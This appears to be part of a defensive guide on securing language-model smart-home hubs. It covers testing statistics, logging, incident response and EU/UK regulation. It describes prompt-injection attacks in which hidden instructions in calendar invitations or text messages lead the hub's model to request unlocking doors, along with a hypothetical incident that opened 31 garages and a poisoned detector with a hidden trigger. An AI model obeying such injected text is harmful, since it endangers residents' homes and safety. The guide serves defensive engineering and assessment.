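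A good language model will ignore most injected instructions and will rarely send a call for 45°C, so these tests may never reach the output check. Testers should repeat them with the model replaced by a small program that always sends the most harmful call. This shows whether the hub stays safe when the model fails completely. They should also combine the cases, for instance by cutting the connection while the malicious invitation is in the model's context.

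The hub should pass or fail based on the physical result. *SMH-Bench* applies this principle in simulation by checking the final state of homes with up to 135 devices. On the test bench, testers can check the lock's final state with its own sensor.

A hub that refused every request would pass the calendar and heating tests, just as the system that blocked every action made no unsafe moves in the 14 no-action clips that Zhang and colleagues filmed. The release test therefore also needs several hundred ordinary requests, with a minimum success rate that the maker sets beforehand.

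Prewritten code should handle outages and failed updates, because language models still handle them poorly. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* tested six models on 25 failures, such as power cuts, cloud outages and updates that needed reversing, and scored them by comparing their commands with the correct ones. The best score was 48.6%, compared with 89.9% on ordinary requests involving several devices. The paper recommends using agents that work in repeated steps to handle failures, but its evidence for this is weak. The best model scored 47.0% without the repeated steps and 48.6% with them, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

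### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the hub fails on a share *p* of a certain kind of request. The chance that it passes *n* independent, randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 14 clean cases, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19, so the hub could still fail on 19% of such requests. For larger tests of n clean cases, 3 / n is a good approximation.

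| Clean cases | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass every case in a 520-case test 59% of the time. Kaur still considers such tests useful if the tester reports the upper limit on the failure rate instead of only "no failures found".

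The formula assumes independent cases, but testers often write one malicious invitation and reword it. If the hub resists the original, it will probably resist the rewordings too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each original and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. Suppose the maker's 3,000 invitations consist of 120 originals with 25 versions each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the test is equivalent to about 880 independent cases, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends a fuller statistical model for the final report.

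Running each case only once is also unreliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each test prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B with different random settings. A single run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. The paper suggests at least three runs per prompt. For a lock, the majority result is the wrong measure, because a hub that wrongly unlocks the door in one run out of 20 has failed. Repeated runs of the same case also don't count as independent cases.

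Results from even 3,000 independent cases apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Real attacks may be closer to the test prompts than ordinary messages are, but there was no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. A hub maker's test results are limited in the same way if its engineers record all the test commands in a quiet office.

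None of these limits holds against an attacker who searches for failures. If the hub obeys one strange wording in a million, 3,000 random cases will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. To find such wordings, the maker needs skilled testers who change their approach as they learn. Kaur points out that 100 prompts from an expert count as only one trial if each prompt is based on the last result.

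To interpret a failed attack, the maker has to know how good the testers are. It can measure this by secretly planting a weakness in some of the hubs it gives them. Suppose they break into 90% of the weakened hubs and 10% of the sound ones, so they fail on 10% of the weakened hubs and 90% of the sound ones. If they then fail to break into the new release, the odds that it has a similar weakness fall by a factor of nine. If they had broken into 85% of the sound hubs, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. The planted weakness has to resemble the real ones, so this method can't cover kinds of weakness that nobody has thought of.

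### From one hub to a million

A failure rate that seems tiny in the laboratory can affect many homes. With a million hubs, ten commands a day and an error rate of 0.01%:

1,000,000 × 10 × 0.0001 = 1,000 wrong actions a day

Most of these errors might involve only the wrong light. But if 1% of commands involve a lock and the error rate is the same for them, ten errors a day will involve a lock. Testing can't show that a fleet this size will have no wrong actions, because the maker would need about 30,000 test cases without an error even to support an error rate of no more than 0.01%.

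Releasing an update to 1% of the hubs first limits the damage only if the maker can detect a problem there. Those 10,000 hubs would carry out about ten wrong actions a day. If owners report one in 20, the maker receives about one report every two days. If the update causes ten times as many wrong actions, reports rise to five a day and staff should notice within days. If it causes only twice as many, reports rise to one a day, and distinguishing that from chance would probably take weeks. The maker therefore also needs to track signs of trouble automatically, such as how often people undo an action within a minute.

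### Simulated residents

Scripted tests leave out the odd things people do at home. *Fuzzing*, automated testing with many varied inputs, can produce some of them. *From Ideal to Real* used language models to play the resident of a simulated smart home.

The home was a single room simulated in the engineering program MATLAB. It had seven devices: a heater, an air conditioner, a humidifier, a vent, a window, a television and a coffee machine. Outdoor temperature and humidity came from a weather station's records for 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a language model acting as the resident received the time, the conditions and the state of each device, and responded with what it would change to be comfortable. Every simulated minute, a checker compared the room with ten rules, such as keeping the window closed when nobody is home. The researchers tried three models, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B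 and Llama2-Chat-13B, and also ran the simulation with no resident making choices.

Without a simulated resident, the room broke only four of the ten rules, and rarely. Adding a resident made violations of every rule more common, and the rules on indoor temperature, indoor humidity and the closed window seemed the most vulnerable. Violations were most frequent in cold weather when there was no resident. With a resident, they were more frequent in hot months, with another peak in January. A maker that tested for a week in spring could miss both seasonal patterns.

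These faults occurred in a simulation. The researchers didn't test real homes or commercial platforms, and they didn't compare the models' choices with those of real people. The models were already old, and some violations may come from the prompt rather than from lifelike behaviour. In the prompt, 1 means "on" for most devices but "closed" for the window, so a model that mixed up the two meanings could leave the window open by mistake. For at least two rules, the English description also differs from the formula that the checker used. One description requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too humid, but its formula requires this when the air is too dry.

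The method is still worth adapting. The hub maker can connect its real control software and output check to a simulated house and have a current model play a forgetful owner, a curious child or a visiting cleaner. The maker should save every choice so engineers can replay a failure. If any simulated person, however unrealistic, can leave the front door unlocked in an empty house, the output check has a bug.

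### What to log

Testing before release can't reproduce every home, so the maker also has to monitor the hubs in use. ETSI requires companies that operate AI systems to log system and user actions, and recommends checking the logs for unexpected behaviour. For the hub, one log entry might contain:

```
request:    r-8841, 14:20
versions:   firmware 42, assistant-large-2026-09-01,
            prompt 57, rules 19
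sources:    speech (recognised voice), calendar (outside text)
requested:  unlock front door
decision:   ask on owner's phone, because of outside text
executed:   nothing (no reply)
sensor:     door locked
```

The log needs separate lines for the requested action and the executed action. If it recorded only what the hub did, this entry would show nothing unusual, and the maker wouldn't know that someone might be attacking the calendar. The hub, the cloud service and the lock all have to record the request number so that investigators can match their records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists logs scattered across different systems as one of the main obstacles to monitoring.

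They also report that monitoring can itself threaten privacy, because times and details of activity may identify people even without their names. The entry above contains no speech or calendar text, but a month of such entries shows when the house is usually empty. It could also help one member of a household spy on another. The maker can limit this in several ways:

- The hub keeps the detailed log itself, encrypted, and deletes entries after 30 days. The maker routinely receives only version numbers, decisions and daily counts.
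- The hub doesn't save audio or pictures for the log. It keeps outside text for a week if the model requested a sensitive action after reading it, and sends that text to the maker only if the owner agrees.
- The phone app shows the owner every door opening and refused request, but not who asked for which light.
- During an incident, the maker sends the hubs a hash of the malicious message. Each hub searches its own stored text and answers only yes or no. This misses reworded copies, but the maker doesn't have to read anybody's messages.

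An intruder with full control of a hub could delete its log, so the hub should send a copy of each lock decision to the cloud service straight away.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects makers of smart devices to explain clearly how they use personal information and to give people tools to exercise their rights over it (*Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry*, 2026). A log that the owner can read and delete in the app would be one such tool.

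### Drift, poisoning, injection or a broken sensor

When wrong actions increase, the pattern of errors can often help identify the cause. One possible cause is *drift*, in which conditions change after training and a model that used to work well gets worse.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Errors grow over weeks in many homes, for example as evenings get darker | The same weights do well on old pictures and badly on new ones |
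| Poisoning | Errors follow one unusual detail, and accuracy is otherwise normal | Adding and removing the detail switches the error on and off |
| Injection | Wrong requests follow particular messages, invitations or web pages | The request disappears when engineers replay the conversation without the outside text |
| Ordinary fault | Errors follow one firmware version, batch of hardware or broken sensor | The error remains when engineers send the command without a model |

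A sudden change in behavior on every hub in the same hour, with no new firmware, suggests that the AI company has changed the hosted model or that somebody has edited the prompt. ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of prompt changes, which would show within minutes whether the prompt had been edited.

These patterns can suggest the wrong cause. For example, if yellow caps came into fashion, errors from the poisoned person-detection model would increase slowly across many homes and look like drift. Engineers should therefore replay a failed request several times, changing only one thing each time: the outside text, the model version, the prompt, the rules or the hub.

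Drift is especially hard to detect because the maker seldom learns what the correct output was. If the detector misses a person in a dark hallway, the log has no record that anyone was there. Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for systems in use are often late, expensive or unavailable. Experts at their workshops also warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The maker could instead pay a few hundred volunteer households to label short clips each month, which would give it a regular measure of accuracy from a small sample.

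### Thirty-one garage doors

Suppose the maker adds support for garage doors to the hub in rules 19 and prompt 57. An engineer copies the settings for window blinds and forgets to mark opening a garage as a sensitive action. Weeks later, an attacker sends thousands of people a text message about a parcel, with hidden instructions to open the garage. When owners ask the hub to read their messages, the model requests the action. The output check detects the mark for outside text, but it asks for confirmation only if the action is also marked as sensitive, so the doors open.

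At 09:10, an automatic alert shows that 31 garage doors opened in an hour just after the hub had read a message. The usual number is two a day.

At 09:15, the engineer on duty disables one capability by sending every hub a signed instruction to refuse requests to open garages. Nobody knows the cause yet, but waiting could expose another 31 homes each hour, while acting needlessly would make some people use the wall button. That button, the remote control and voice commands to close the door all keep working, as do the lights and heating. The maker alerts the owners of open garages rather than closing the doors remotely, because a car or a child might be underneath.

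*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises revoking credentials and preserving logs, conversations, retrieved text and copies of the agent's memory. On the hub, these steps have to come before anyone clears the conversations. The engineers also suspend any memories and scheduled actions that hubs saved after reading the message.

At 10:30, the engineers replay one conversation to find the cause. Without the message, the model sends no request to open the garage. With the message and version 18 of the rules, the model sends the request, but the check blocks it because those rules don't mention garages. The attack is therefore an injection, and the mistake in version 19 let the request through.

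The maker restores a known good set by returning every hub to rules 18, prompt 56 and the model version it had tested with them. Restoring only the rules would be safe but confusing, because prompt 57 would still describe the model as able to open garages, and the hub would keep offering to do so. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends rehearsing rollback, including tool versions, settings and any changes to the format of stored memory. It also recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling a new version. Opening a garage can be one, because a rollback cannot recover a bicycle stolen while the door was open.

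The company phones the 31 households or sends them an urgent notification, telling them when the door opened and advising them to check the garage and any door from it into the house. It also briefly explains to other owners with garage doors what has stopped working and when it should return. ETSI recommends that companies support users during and after an incident, and that contracts describe how. Some laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents to authorities.

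The engineers add the message, and reworded versions of it, to the release test. They confirm that rules 19, the faulty version, fail the new test, because otherwise it wouldn't catch the fault. They also add a broader test that rejects any rules in which an action that opens the house isn't classed as sensitive. They then release rules 20, starting with 1% of hubs.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates a similar sequence. After each tool call, the agent checks whether any incident matching a plain-language description has occurred. If it finds one, it repairs the damage with its own tools, stops the task and writes a rule to block similar plans. In tests on three types of agent, the system detected more than 90% of incidents, and more than 95% of repairs and new rules succeeded. For the garage, however, the check would come after the door had opened, and the model making it would have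 just read the attacker's message. A model could usefully draft the new rule, but ordinary code should raise the alarm and a person should approve the rule.

### When to roll back

Rolling back was the right choice for the garage doors because the fault came with a recent change and the earlier release had no serious flaw. If the earlier release had a security flaw that attackers already knew how to use, the maker should instead keep the capability disabled until it has a corrected version. Rollback may be impossible if the AI company has retired the old hosted model, or if new firmware has changed the memory format to one the old software can't read.

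The maker should write down these choices before an incident, including who can disable a capability without asking a manager. One unauthorised door opening could be enough to disable that capability, while switching the wrong lights might justify a rollback only if the error rate doubles. ETSI requires companies to test their incident and recovery plans as well as write them. The maker could disable the lock tool on a few dozen test hubs without warning, restore an earlier set and measure how long each step takes. Some of the hubs should be offline at the start, because a hub that reconnects two days later must receive the instruction to disable the tool before it accepts any other command.

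### End of support

People may keep using a hub for years after its last update. The maker should announce at the time of sale when updates will end, and remind owners one year before that date and again one month before. The last update should leave the hub safe without further repairs. It can turn off the features that read outside text and control doors through the cloud, but keep the light switches, the heating schedule and other functions that work within the home. When the cloud service closes, the maker should revoke every hub's credential so that attackers can't use a flaw found later to send lock commands through an abandoned server.

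Some owners will keep using the hub after security updates end, so the final message should explain the remaining risk in practical terms. "Your hub no longer receives security updates. Disconnect it from your front door lock" is more useful than a notice that the product has reached its end of life.

### Resale and deletion

After a hub is sold second-hand, the buyer might read the seller's data, and the seller might still be able to unlock the buyer's door. A factory reset that clears only the hub doesn't fully prevent either problem, because the household's data and permissions are stored in several places.

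| Place | What it holds | What a reset has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Wi-Fi password, voice profiles, log, memories | Destroy the key that encrypts the storage |
| Lock | Door codes and paired phones | Delete them in the lock itself |
| Maker's cloud service | Account link, conversations, scheduled actions | Unlink every user and delete the data |
| Connected services | Permission to read calendars and messages | Cancel the permission |
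| AI company | Recent requests, depending on the contract | Delete them within the agreed time |
| Training data | Clips that the household agreed to share | Remove them and record which models used them |

Destroying the encryption key is more reliable than overwriting files, because flash memory often keeps old copies in areas that ordinary software can't reach. The app should show the result for each place separately. If the calendar company doesn't respond, the seller needs to know that the permission may still exist.

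Sellers often forget to reset a device, and a hub fixed to a wall may be sold along with the house. The new occupant should be able to reset it by holding a button inside the case. The reset must erase everything and cut off the previous account, without showing the new occupant any old data. A thief could also reset the hub this way, but would not get the data that was on it.

Deleting a clip from the training data doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The maker can leave the clip out the next time it trains the detector, and should tell customers about this delay before they agree to share anything. ETSI requires companies to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when they retire a model or system. The maker should test this deletion by resetting a few used hubs, removing their storage chips and trying to recover the Wi-Fi password.

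## What laws, standards and labels require, and how to judge a claim

EN 304 223, ETSI's standard for AI models and systems, is voluntary. It uses "shall" for what a company must do to claim that it follows the standard, and "should" for recommendations. For example, it requires companies to delete a retired model's data, but no regulator enforces that rule. The laws that hub makers must follow contain much less about AI, and the most important one is only partly in force.

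### What binds a maker, and from when

| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | UK product security regime | Rules on passwords, flaw reporting and update periods |
| 1 August 2025 | EU radio equipment rules | Basic cybersecurity for most wireless devices |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 11 September 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents |
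| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | EU Cyber Resilience Act | All its other duties for makers |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Under the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, a maker can't use a shared default password, must publish a way to report security problems, and must state the minimum period for which it will supply security updates. The maker chooses that period, so even a very short one is lawful. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. These rules don't cover an AI model's training, inputs or behavior.

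In the EU, the radio equipment rules protect networks, personal data and payments. A new regulation will replace them on 11 December 2027, according to *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*, a notice from the Chinese research institute CAICT. The Cyber Resilience Act takes over that day.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly all connected hardware and software sold in the EU. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) still gives December 2027 as the start of the main duties, so the year's changes to related laws haven't moved the date. Products sold before then are exempt from those duties unless the maker later modifies them substantially. Adding a language model to an old hub through an update could well count as a substantial modification.

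Four of the duties matter most for the hub.

- **Bill of materials.** The maker has to keep a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. It doesn't have to publish it. A list that meets only this minimum could name Ollama and leave out the llama.cpp inside it.
- **Support.** The maker has to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Each security update has to stay available for at least ten years, and buyers have to see the month and year when support ends.
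- **Components.** The maker has to exercise due diligence over other people's components, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in one, it has to tell the people who maintain it, and if it writes a fix, it has to share the code. A maker that patches llama.cpp for its own hubs could not keep the patch to itself.
- **Risk assessment.** The maker has to document the product's cybersecurity risks and keep the assessment up to date.

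The Act's essential requirements do not mention models, training data or prompts. The closest one protects commands against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised. It is debatable whether that covers a malicious calendar invitation that causes a lock to open. The owner didn't authorise the unlocking, but the maker's own system produced the command and nobody altered it on its way to the lock. An assessor can avoid this dispute by relying on the Act's general duty to provide security appropriate to the risks and asking where the risk assessment deals with such invitations.

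The Act also covers remote processing that the maker designs, or has designed on its behalf, if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The hub's cloud service is therefore covered, and a cloud flaw like SharkNinja's would be too. Services that another company designs outside the maker's responsibility aren't covered, and these probably include a rented general-purpose language model. The Act required the Commission to address remote processing in its guidance, which has now been published (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*), so a maker should check its own case there.

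### Assistants, locks, cameras and toys

The Act classes some home products as "important", which can mean a stricter assessment. *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII* (cyberresilienceact.eu) lists general-purpose virtual assistants for the home, smart door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarms. Connected toys are included only if they have location tracking or social features such as speaking or filming, according to the wording reproduced by SpringLex (2024). The hub is covered as a virtual assistant, but robot vacuums are not listed, so their makers can assess their own products.

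Makers of important products in this class can also do their own assessment, but only if they fully apply harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal) or an equivalent that the Act recognises. Otherwise, an independent organisation called a notified body has to examine whatever the standards don't cover.

Those standards are late. In July 2026 the Commission proposed extending their deadlines by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces the first one, but a published standard gives a maker no legal benefit until the Official Journal lists it. If the relevant standards aren't listed in time, all makers of smart locks or assistants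 will need a notified body at the same time. Under the Act, governments should try to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026.

### Reporting deadlines

The reporting duties have applied since September 2026, including to products already in people's homes. A maker must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For an incident, it is due one month after the fuller notification. The maker must also inform affected users.

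Suppose the garage-door attack hit customers in the EU. An incident counts as severe if it harms the product's ability to protect important functions, and control of a garage door is surely one. The automatic alert came at 09:10, so a cautious maker would send the early warning by 09:10 the next day, even though its engineers didn't understand the cause until 10:30. The mistake in rules 19 is probably also an actively exploited vulnerability. If so, the final report on it would be due 14 days after the maker blocked garage requests, which it did on the first morning.

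### Where the AI Act reaches the home

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and few home hubs will qualify. But a maker whose AI talks to people already has to make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the 2026 amendments didn't postpone this duty. It also says that older systems that generate speech or text have until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's rules on marking synthetic content.

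The amendments postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A toy that tries to recognise a child's emotions could fall into this group. For AI built into products under EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This group normally includes an AI only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment.

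The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems explicitly covers data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. A product can meet this requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, but only if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires. The maker of a high-risk toy therefore can't ignore poisoning, even though the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements don't mention it.

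### Voluntary standards and marks for devices

ETSI's other relevant standard, EN 303 645, is the usual baseline for consumer devices, and the UK took its three requirements from it. It also has provisions on secure storage, encrypted communication, outages and deletion of personal data. It requires devices to check the authenticity of updates received over a network and to validate input data, but it only recommends secure boot. Input validation means checking that data has the right type and range, so a calendar title with hidden instructions passes because it is valid text.

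The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind the Matter smart-home standard, combined EN 303 645 with American and Singaporean requirements in a single certification in 2024. Certified products can carry the Alliance's Product Security Verified mark. ISO/IEC 27404 describes how organisations can set up and run labelling schemes for consumer devices. The level on a label matters. In Singapore's scheme, the lowest of the four levels covers basics such as passwords and updates, and only the highest includes penetration testing by a laboratory.

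No product carries the US Cyber Trust Mark yet. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) hopes to have labels on products in 2027 but hasn't settled the security controls or the tests. UL, the first lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025, and the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance in April 2026. The scheme doesn't cover third-party components that the maker doesn't control, so it probably excludes the hub's rented language model too.

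The FCC is taking comments until 23 December 2026 on how often makers should renew the Cyber Trust Mark for their products. Nextgov/FCW's *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that an advisory committee wanted five years, to ease the burden on makers, while the FCC's security bureau prefers three. Either period is long for a hub whose language model may change several times a year. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and children's products.

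### EN 304 223 by layer

A hub's maker has most of the duties in EN 304 223 because the maker counts as both a developer, which creates or adapts AI, and a system operator, which deploys it.

ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of any model components they share, and requires anyone who intends to use a released model to re-run its evaluations. It doesn't require signatures, so a publisher can comply by posting a hash next to the download. Companies must also have ways to authenticate the models they hold, so a maker that never checked the hash would not meet the requirement. ETSI only recommends that developers document a model's limits and likely failures, but it requires operators to explain these to users.

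The rules on training data similarly require developers to document the origin and use of public data, but only recommend recording the web address and time of collection, which would help to trace a poisoned page. No provision mentions searching a finished model for a backdoor.

The standard requires makers to follow secure supply-chain practices for dependencies and to assess the AI-specific risks of each external component. It also requires them to investigate their outside providers, but only recommends making sure that those providers follow the standard. Operators must tell users before they update a model. This will be hard for the hub's maker, which can warn users about updates to the hosted model only if the AI company gives it notice.

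The provisions on prompts overlap. One recommends ("should") an audit log of changes to the system prompt, but another requires ("shall") developers to keep an audit trail covering the management of models, datasets and prompts throughout their lives. A maker could argue that it doesn't need a log of every edit, but one that can't produce any history of its prompts has probably broken the second provision. The system shall also withstand adversarial attacks, and shall have only the permissions it needs on other systems (provision 5.1.2-6).

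No provision names a check on the model's outputs before a physical action. The nearest ones fall short in different ways:

- Least permissions would keep the lock tool away from a model that doesn't need it. The hub's model does need it, and the provision doesn't say when the model may use it.
- Human oversight (5.1.4) is a "should". If a maker relies on oversight to control a risk, it shall build technical measures to support it, but a maker that doesn't rely on oversight escapes that duty.
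- Developers should evaluate outputs to make sure that they don't give users unintended influence over the system. This describes an evaluation of the model, not a decision about each command.
- The standard defines "guardrails" as constraints on an AI system's outputs and behaviour, then mentions them only in a list of things that documentation should include.

An assessor who wants to insist on an output check has a better argument in provision 5.1.2-2, which requires systems to withstand "AI system failure". A hub that unlocks the door whenever its model wrongly outputs an unlock command hasn't withstood the failure. That reading is reasonable, but a maker could dispute it.

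### The five layers against the main texts

In this table, "by name" means the text mentions the subject, and "general" means a broader duty reasonably covers it. The Cyber Resilience Act column shows the law as it applies from December 2027.

| Layer | UK regime | Cyber Resilience Act | EN 303 645 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and integrity of models | Absent | Required, general | Recommended, general | Required, by name |
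| Records and checks of training data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required, by name |
| Tracking of dependencies | Absent | Required, by name | Recommended, general | Required, by name |
| Control of prompts and outside text | Absent | Required, general (disputable) | Absent | Required, general; log of prompt changes recommended |
| Output check before physical action | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent; human oversight recommended |

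None of the four texts requires an output check by name, so a maker could truthfully claim to follow all of them and still connect the language model directly to the lock. The AI Act's high-risk rules come closer, since they require that a person be able to oversee and stop the system, but they won't apply to most hubs.

### Questions for an assessor

A claim such as "secure by design" or "compliant with EN 304 223" needs supporting evidence. These questions are meant to get evidence that a maker can produce only if it has done the security work.

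| Layer | Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answers that should not satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Which model files are on a hub bought today, and where did each come from? | Hashes read from that hub, matched to signed records that lead back to the publisher | "The firmware is signed." "We use a leading open model." |
| Training data | If this source were poisoned, which models would be affected? | A live search of the records for a source and week that the assessor picks | "Accuracy is 99%." "Our supplier guarantees clean data." |
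| Dependencies | Which products contain this flawed component, and can an attacker reach it? | An SBOM with nested components, and the settings on a real hub | "Our scanner found nothing." |
| Prompts | What can a stranger's text make the model request? | Results from testers who adapted their attacks, with the number of attempts | "We tell the model to ignore such text." "Our filter stops 99%." |
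| Output checks | What does the door do if the model always requests the worst action? | The lock's own sensor readings from a test with the model replaced | "The model has safety training." "The user has to confirm." |

Every answer should include a date and the versions of the firmware, model, prompt and rules. Without them, the assessor can't tell whether the evidence applies to the product now on sale.

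Suppose an assessor buys a hub in a shop and asks its maker these questions. The maker has a good answer for the person detector, because the model's hash matches the final entry in records that trace each change back to the publisher's signature. For the hosted language model, the maker can show only a dated version name and daily test results. The assessor should record this as a limit on what anyone can verify.

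The assessor then picks a photo contractor and a week in March, and within minutes the maker lists the pictures and the two detector versions trained on them. The maker says it doesn't know what data the original downloaded detector was trained on. This answer is more useful than a supplier's guarantee, because the assessor now knows where to look next. A hidden trigger could still stop the camera from noticing a burglar, so the assessor should ask whether a separate door or motion sensor would raise the alarm.

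The SBOM lists llama.cpp, and the maker states that attackers can't reach the severe server flaw because the idle option is off. The assessor checks the setting on the purchased hub and finds that it is off.

The maker's answer on prompts is weaker. It reports testing 3,000 malicious invitations, none of which unlocked a door, but they were all small variations on 120 originals, and nobody adapted an attack after it failed. The assessor should accept this as evidence about common attacks, but ask for a test by independent experts before accepting any claim about determined attackers.

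To support its claim that "the user has to confirm", the maker demonstrates that the output checks keep the front door locked whatever command the model outputs. The assessor asks for the same test on every action that could open the house. With version 19 of the rules installed, the garage door opens without confirmation, so the claim does not hold for the product as a whole.

### What a buyer can learn from a label

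A label can tell a buyer roughly how long the maker will supply updates for a device, whether someone checked its basic security, and where to find instructions for setting it up safely. The QR code on the Cyber Trust Mark would lead to this sort of information. It helps someone choose between a hub with five years of support and one with none stated.

The Cyber Resilience Act will require the hub to carry the CE mark, by which the maker declares that the product meets the EU rules that apply to it. A notified body's number appears beside the mark only if that body assessed the maker's whole quality system. If a notified body examined the product's design instead, the mark looks the same as it does on a product that the maker assessed alone. A buyer can check which was done in the full declaration of conformity, which has to name the notified body and the certificate. The body's detailed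 report stays private unless the maker agrees to release it.

No label described here shows which language model interprets the household's speech, whether the model has changed since the assessment, or whether a stranger's message can cause the door to unlock. A buyer can ask the maker two questions that need no technical knowledge: "Can I turn off voice control of the lock?" and "What happens if I ask the hub to read my messages and then to open the door?" A maker that has built an output check can answer the second question precisely.

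### Should baseline rules cover AI?

The case for including AI in the baseline is that every maker has to follow it, which is true of no other set of rules. Careful companies will adopt EN 304 223 anyway, but the ones most likely to connect a model directly to a lock will do only what the law requires. Buyers can't make up for this by choosing safer devices, because they can't see any of the five layers in a shop.

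The opposing case is that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is deliberately neutral about technology so that it doesn't need rewriting for each new kind of product, and that standards can supply the details and change faster. The science is also unsettled. Attackers got around Google's first fixes within months, and nobody can certify that a model is free of backdoors. No one knows how to prevent prompt injection, so if a law required makers to do it, assessors would end up checking paperwork instead.

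The other objection is cost, which affects small companies most because an assessment costs about the same however many units they sell. If the extra testing and outside review cost €50,000 (an invented figure), a maker of 5,000 hubs would pay €10 per hub, while a maker of a million would pay 5 cents.

Companies complain about the existing rules. DigitalEurope, a technology industry association, argues in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that the Act's dates should depend on when harmonised standards are available, and that self-assessment should be allowed in the meantime where appropriate. A November 2026 press release, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten*, calls for a slimmer Act to relieve Germany's mid-sized firms.

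The Act lets small companies use simpler technical documentation and pay lower assessment fees, and it exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. These allowances reduce the cost of paperwork and assessment but not the cost of building and testing a safe product.

The law shouldn't treat all five layers alike. A legal duty to document all training data would be hard on small makers, because few public models have documentation that names even one training dataset. Many small makers would have to buy models from the few large companies that could supply the records, and the records still wouldn't show that the data was clean. A duty to resist prompt injection would be hard to test fairly.

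An output check has neither problem. It works with any model, and a laboratory can test it in an afternoon by replacing the model with a deliberately harmful program. A baseline rule could forbid a product from unlocking, opening or heating anything beyond fixed limits based on a model's output alone. A small maker would need some engineering time to comply, but no research, and the rule wouldn't affect a plug-in timer.
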